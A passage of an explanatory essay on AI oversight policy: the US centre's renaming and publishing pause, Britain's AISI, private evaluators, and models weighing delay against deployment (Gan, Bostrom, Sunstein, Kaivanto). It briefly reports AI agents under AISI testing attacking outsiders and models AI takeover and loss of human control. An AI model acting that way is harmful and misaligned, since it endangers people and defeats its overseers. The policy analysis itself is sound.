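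In June, a presidential order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Officials also told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* calls this a pause while the government carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter that the centre's public reports on weaknesses in Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

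By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

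| | AI Safety Institute, to early 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to May 2026 | CAISI and CAISSI, since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Small team, with Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of AI safety | Still small; one director removed after four days | Some departures; Christiano still there in July; no permanent director since then |
| Money from Congress | Up to $10 million a year | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
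| Mandate | Testing and guidance on AI safety | National security risks, foreign models, help for industry | The same, but other agencies run classified cyber benchmarks |
| Output | Two joint evaluations published in late 2024 | Evaluations of Chinese models published; more than 40 evaluations completed in all by May 2026 | Testing continues, but few results are public |

The centre has not been entirely silent. The results of its July test of Kimi K3, conducted with its British counterpart, became public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale published a test of chemical risks that it had developed with the centre. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could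 not.

Most of what the centre has lost could come back quickly. Officials could lift the restriction on publishing in a day and release the reports they have held back, though by then some of the models they cover would be obsolete. Appointing a permanent director might take months. It would probably take longer to persuade good researchers that the next director will last, or to convince outsiders that the White House has not edited the findings.

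Congress could make the centre harder to dismantle by writing it into law. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to do so, with $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would also cap the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

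### What Britain kept

Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute. The government announced in February 2025 that the institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI) and concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse. It would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and money, and went on publishing research on whether people could lose control of AI, so the new name is weak evidence about its capacity.

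Estimates of AISI's funding advantage depend on what people count as American funding. ABC News puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer counts $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund, and finds that Britain spends almost six times as much. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer adds that AISI has more than three times as many staff, and that OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several weaknesses in their recent models but credited the American centre with none. That is weak evidence about skill, because the Americans may have reported their findings privately. A larger budget also does not prevent mistakes, as AISI found in July when agents it was testing attacked outsiders.

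Neither institute can order a company to do anything. AISI seems to have more influence because its staff work closely with the rest of the government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Another government would therefore need more than the same budget to achieve the same effect.

### "Radical optionality"

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock argued that governments should start building the capacity to oversee AI right away, and should hold off on strict rules that they do not yet know how to write. They assume that AI could, within ten years, transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such AI would do or how best to govern it. They also assume that its military uses would force governments to supervise it in some way, and that the institutions to do that well take years to build.

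Developers would have to report to the government on their most capable models, publish the less sensitive information and eventually allow audits. The law would protect employees who warned officials of a serious danger, even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would test models, help companies guard their weights against foreign spies, and hire more experts than they need now. They might also keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies. Congress would leave state AI laws in place until it decided what should replace them.

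Winter and Bullock would also let an agency define which models a rule covers, because a legislature cannot update a definition fast enough. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

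The "radical" part is the spending, which they would allow to be "almost unlimited". They argue that even a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money would be acceptable. A programme that costs $100 million and has a 5 per cent chance of helping is worth paying for if the help would be worth more than $2 billion, which is less than a hundredth of one per cent of a year's American output. If their first assumption is right, the help would easily be worth that much. But they acknowledge that money is only part of the problem. AI companies pay far more than governments, and American agencies hire slowly. A cap on technical experts, like the one in Obernolte's bill, would limit hiring however much Congress spent.

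One objection to keeping this capacity is that officials with the means to regulate will look for reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock call this giving the government a hammer, and accept that the worry is legitimate. They answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. The second point is stronger than the first. The history of other technologies shows that agencies tend to persist and acquire supporters, and once developers file reports, a government can easily go on to require them to act on the contents.

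A government with weak capacity can still regulate drastically. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the administration's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a chaotic ban on their use by foreigners. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but its findings had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over. Spending alone would not solve the government's failure to use the capacity it had.

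The opposite objection is that preparation may come too late. If a government starts building the necessary institutions in January 2027 and needs three years, they will be ready in 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. Someone who accepts both figures cannot rely on preparing first and regulating afterwards. Bullock himself suggested to Transformer that Congress might do nothing until "some scary thing happens" and then suddenly strengthen the centre, which is the late start the essay warns against. Even a good agency cannot recall model weights that a developer published before the agency was ready.

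Winter and Bullock accept that preparation could stop being sufficient, and they support rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a legislature could pass a rule now that requires a licence for any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Officials would still need the skill to recognize when a model had met the condition, so a conditional rule makes capacity more valuable. Passing the rule now also commits the legislature to a substantive rule earlier than the rest of the essay recommends.

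A third objection is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents. For this reason, the proposals leave out broader emergency powers, even though a true emergency might call for them. Skill at testing models seems much less dangerous in the hands of such a government than the power to seize models.

### Can private evaluators do the job?

In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. If the government does not check, private evaluators might. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either test their own models or choose who does. It proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators independently.

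Two companies have since given independent evaluators much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

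These limits are a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but readers cannot check what a company has removed or why. A delay may matter more, because if a report on a model appears three months late, the company may already have replaced the model.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place permanently inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because American bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts. However, examiners must keep their findings secret, so METR can tell the public much more than they can, and at present probably more than CAISI can.

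Private evaluators can therefore replace some parts of oversight capacity much better than others. They have expert staff and, at these two companies, deeper access than most governments. They also preserve skills that a government could hire back later, which makes cuts to public agencies easier to reverse. But they have no legal powers and cannot normally draw on secret intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model. Winter and Bullock point out that even the leading proposals for private regulation of AI rely on a competent government office to license private regulators and dismiss bad ones.

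Access depends on the companies, since no American law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to give it to these evaluators. A company under pressure from a rival or its investors could decline to renew an agreement just when the findings matter most. Congress could require access, but it would then need officials who could tell whether a company was obstructing the evaluators.

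## How can the two kinds of irreversibility be weighed against each other?

A government usually has to decide about AI before anyone knows how permanent its mistakes would be, but it can at least compare how long it expects each mistake to last. In the earlier two-period example, an uncorrectable mistake lasted exactly one more period. In practice, legislators might need four years to lift a ban that an agency and established firms defend, while a dangerous model might remain a threat for two years until defenders catch up.

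Let *m* be the number of further periods for which a harmful technology stays in use if the government cannot withdraw it, and *n* the number for which a needless ban stays in force if the government cannot lift it. The government should ban the technology now if

*pD*(1 + *dm*) > (1 − *p*)*B*(1 + *rn*).

As before, *p* is the chance that the technology is harmful, *D* is the harm in each period, *B* is the benefit in each period, *d* is the chance that the government cannot undo deployment, and *r* is the chance that it cannot lift the ban.

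Suppose *p* = 0.3, *D* = 100, *B* = 40, *d* = 0.8, *m* = 2 and *r* = 0.5. The expected harm from allowing the technology is 30 × (1 + 1.6) = 78. The expected benefit missed under a ban is 28 × (1 + 0.5*n*), which reaches 78 when *n* is about 3.6. The government should therefore ban the technology if a ban that gets stuck would last three periods, since the missed benefit is 70, and allow the technology if the ban would last four, since the missed benefit is then 84.

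That break-even point rises from 1.25 periods to 6.7 when the technology's chance of being harmful rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Nobody can estimate the danger of frontier AI that precisely, so the formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for producing an answer.

The formula uses only the average length of each mistake. A 10 per cent chance that a ban lasts 40 periods counts the same as a certainty that it lasts four, so officials cannot ignore an unlikely outcome if it would last a very long time. A permanent mistake would cause an infinite loss unless people discount the future. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a permanent yearly loss counts as 25 years of that loss. If deployment had an 80 per cent chance of being permanent, its expected harm would be 30 × (1 + 0.8 × 25) = 630. A ban with an even chance of being permanent would have an expected loss of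 378. The chance of a permanent ban would have to exceed 86 per cent before the government should allow the technology.

The formula leaves out rivals, whose deployment could harm the country even under a ban. If a stuck ban would last two periods, the ban is better by 78 to 56, but only if a rival's deployment would bring the country no more than 28 per cent of the harm.

It also assumes that somebody survives to correct the mistake. If the technology killed everyone, people would lose its benefits and everything else they valued, and learning the truth after the first period would help nobody.

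Finally, the formula treats the risks as separate when they may be linked. A long ban could make the technology safer by giving researchers time, or more dangerous if companies kept adding chips and then resumed development at great speed. The chance of being stuck with the technology may also depend on how harmful it is, because a government will probably try harder to withdraw a technology that is hurting people than one that merely disappoints. So *d* should be the chance of failing to withdraw a technology that everyone knows to be harmful.

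### A ceiling on danger and a deadline from a rival

Gan's model of risk ceilings includes all three of these missing elements in a simplified form. It covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts. Catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control, and safety research makes every later AI model less dangerous. The rival is represented only by a deadline. A regulator promises that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival would need about a year to catch up.

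Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. By the end of the period, just running the most capable model without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, and the research were as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, even 30 months would be too short, and no rule would let the regulator keep both promises.

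That calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI, so Gan also looks for a policy that companies could follow. Under *learn-then-replay*, companies stop advancing AI for 12 months and use all their computing power for safety research. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so they can follow the full-speed development path exactly a year late with an eighth of it instead of the usual half. They use the other seven-eighths for safety research throughout.

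Learn-then-replay keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the model's main full-speed case. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years under this policy. They get no value in the first two years, because companies serve nobody until development is complete. If safety research is between 57 and 69 per cent as productive as assumed, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.

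If a regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, companies could pause for 7.5 months and keep serving some customers afterwards. Five-year services would fall by 4.1 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 per cent. Better evidence about how well safety research works could therefore reduce the loss of services by about two-thirds.

The main inputs are again the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the year that a rival would need. Gan notes that other forecasters put the danger far lower. One group gave a 25 per cent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. If the danger and the ceiling fall together, the required productivity stays the same, but the policy prevents much less harm and still requires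 a similar sacrifice.

The ceiling also sets only a weak limit on the total risk. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 77 per cent. The chance under learn-then-replay is much lower because the danger stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

The result also depends on whether safety research on today's models still protects people from later ones. In a related calculation, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent if all the knowledge carries over. If half of it is lost as AI advances, and research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best time to pause is after about nine months, which leaves a 27 per cent chance. Pausing at the start would leave 30 per cent, so the timing matters much less than whether the knowledge lasts.

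Gan reports lost services and the chance of catastrophe side by side without converting one into the other. People can therefore use the model to see what services would be lost under a policy, but they still have to decide whether safety is worth that loss.

### Is delay really the reversible choice?

Many people think delaying AI is obviously worth the losses it would cause, because a country can correct an unnecessary delay, unlike extinction or a permanent loss of control. This is the argument from ruin applied to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, call for a worldwide ban on developing it. Others would support an indefinite halt even if the risk were much smaller.

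Bostrom replies that delay also causes irreversible harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might have cured many of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

In his simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

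A second model lets people wait while safety improves. The yearly death rate is *h*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *h*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk from launching starts at *x* and falls continuously at rate *k*. Someone who launches after *t* years gives the average person an expected remaining life of

(1 − e^(−*h*₀*t*))/*h*₀ + e^(−*h*₀*t*)(1 − *x*e^(−*kt*))/*h*₁ years.

The first part is the number of years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by 1,400 years. The total is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk falls to (*h*₀ − *h*₁)/(*h*₀ + *k*), or immediately if the risk is already lower.

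Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and safety research reduces it by 10 per cent a year, which makes *k* about 0.105. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent, after 8.1 months. If the risk started at 50 per cent, the best time would be after 9.4 years, when it had fallen to the same level.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk is 20% today | Wait if risk is 50% today | Wait if risk is 95% today |
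|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader of Bostrom's online version found this misprint by rerunning the model. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

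More detailed versions of the model change the length of the wait. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, they should wait 2.6 years in the main example instead of 8.1 months. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should not wait at all. Bostrom also finds that if safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, the best plan is usually to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

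This is closer to Gan's advice to learn first than it seems, because the early pause in Gan's model begins when AI can already automate software engineering. The two positions differ mainly on how much researchers can learn before they have the final system.

### The 97 per cent objection

One reader of Bostrom's paper changed its simplest model by replacing the chance that everyone dies with the certainty that a fixed share of people die. In this version, launching superintelligence would kill exactly 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. People would live another 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now, so the model favours the launch. Almost everyone would call such a launch monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares about future generations, it is better than a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have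 children.

Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not which risks are acceptable. He also said that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes even if the victims are chosen by lot. The objection is still a good reason not to use average lifespan as the only standard. The 97 per cent figure also depends on giving a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, launching is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 per cent.

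The model gives no weight to people who are not yet born, which Häggström criticizes in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and does not claim that the model settles policy. In reply to readers, he pointed out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. This supports giving future people a low weight, but not zero.

Even a low weight can make a large difference. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, waiting 8.1 months gives people an expected 1,121 years of life. Waiting five years gives them 1,094, just over 2 per cent less, but reduces the risk of extinction from 18.6 to 11.8 per cent. The same reader calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait about 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent.

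Häggström also objects that the model mostly ignores what living people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in return for a thousand years of life. Nobody has tested this guess on a representative sample, but Bostrom also says that people may care about things the model leaves out.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, someone with five years left to live would do best to launch at any risk below 65 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent. Bostrom accepts that old, ill and poor people have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch.

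The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient decides only for himself or herself. Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. That consent would make the decision fairer, but delay would still harm a dying person who wanted to take the risk.

### Could the benefits be as unlimited as the harm?

Some defenders of precaution argue that extinction is infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI may not be "more finite, in any meaningful way" than its harms. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have destroyed civilization, and a society made richer by AI might spend more on preventing disasters. They add that restraint in democracies might not reduce the overall danger if authoritarian states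 kept developing AI.

Their reply is a strong argument against giving up AI permanently but a much weaker one against delaying it. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and that advanced AI would remove them. Without AI, the chance of extinction over 1,000 years would be about 63 per cent. A ten-year delay would carry only about a 1 per cent chance of extinction from those dangers, so it would reduce the overall risk of extinction if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 1 percentage point. The argument about authoritarian states depends on how long those states would need to catch up and whether they would join an agreement.

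Winter and Bullock accept that nobody can yet determine scientifically whether the possible benefits outweigh the risks, so they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. That record is reassuring about ordinary harms but much less so about extinction, because it could not include a technology that killed everyone.

### Choosing when both sides contain a catastrophe

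If both deploying AI and delaying it might lead to a catastrophe, the choice depends partly on how people compare them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a system has a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, and otherwise brings a gain of 40. Delaying it has a 2 per cent chance of an equally bad catastrophe, such as a pandemic that the system would have stopped, and otherwise brings no gain or loss.

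| Method | What people compare | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average outcomes | Deploy (−12 against −20) |
| Catastrophic precaution | Average outcomes, with extra weight on catastrophes | Delay if the extra weight is above about 27% |
| Maximin | Worst outcomes | A tie |
| Kaivanto's error costs | Expected cost of wrongly blocking and of wrongly allowing | Test first (57 against 49) |

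Comparing expected values takes both catastrophes into account, but the answer can depend on a difference in probability that nobody can measure. For example, a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe from deployment, instead of 5 per cent, could make delay the better option. The method also fails if people treat both catastrophes as infinitely bad, because both options then have an infinite expected loss, however much the catastrophes' probabilities differ.

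Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. Part of the case for it is that it corrects two common mistakes. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off precautions that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. Correcting these mistakes justifies only the precautions that expected value already supports. A third reason, that people may be unable to assign probabilities at all, can justify going further.

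One way to apply the principle is to multiply every catastrophic loss by the same weight *w*. Deploying is then worth 38 − 50*w* and delaying −20*w*, so delay is better if *w* is above about 1.27. Extra weight on catastrophes makes ordinary benefits matter less and favours the option with the smaller chance of catastrophe. If delay had the larger chance, the same weight would strengthen the case for deploying. A government that follows the principle would also spend money on reducing both dangers, for example by preparing for pandemics during a delay.

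*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. Sunstein considers this method for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, which may include AI. If only deployment could cause extinction, maximin would rule out deployment even if the chance were one in a billion. If delay could cause extinction too, maximin would favor neither option, even if one were a thousand times more likely to cause it. Sunstein warns that maximin runs into serious problems if eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or possible "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. A permanent ban on advanced AI might do all three.

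Kaivanto starts from the two mistakes a regulator can make, blocking a harmless innovation and allowing a harmful one. The regulator multiplies the loss from each mistake by the probability that the innovation is harmless or harmful, respectively. In the example, the system has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless. If it is, blocking it would forgo the gain of 40 and add an expected loss of 20 from the other catastrophe, so the expected loss from wrongly blocking is 0.95 × (40 + 20) = 57. The expected loss from wrongly allowing is 0.05 × (1,000 − 20) = 49.

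If wrongly allowing an innovation has a far higher expected loss than wrongly blocking it, the regulator should block it without waiting for more evidence (a red light). If wrongly blocking it has a far higher expected loss, the regulator should allow it (a green light). If neither expected loss is far higher, the regulator should wait and monitor (an amber light). The width of the amber range depends partly on how well tests can distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones. The duration formula compares the same two mistakes, but a regulator who uses it decides before seeing any test results.

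Suppose harmful systems score two standard deviations higher, on average, than harmless ones on a test of danger. The best rule is to block any system that scores more than about 1.08 standard deviations above the harmless average. This rule would wrongly block 14 per cent of harmless systems and miss 18 per cent of harmful ones. The expected loss from mistakes would be about 17, compared with 49 if the regulator simply allowed the system. A slow test may still not be worth waiting for, because this calculation leaves out what happens during the wait.

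Kaivanto expects regulatory sandboxes to work for particular uses of AI, because officials can limit the size of a trial and so the damage from a mistake. The largest feared catastrophes come from general-purpose models, but he does not think sandboxes suit these models, because they have too many possible uses for anyone to estimate credibly how much damage a mistake would do.

Testing also cannot settle a dispute between people who refuse to make trade-offs. Kaivanto describes *protected values*, which people will not give up for any amount of something else. One group may reject any risk of extinction from AI, while another rejects any rule that lets people die of diseases AI might have cured. A regulator that accepted both demands could neither block the system nor allow it. Testing similarly fails to persuade people who distrust the scientists, because they will ignore the results and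 decide based on which mistake they think would be worse.
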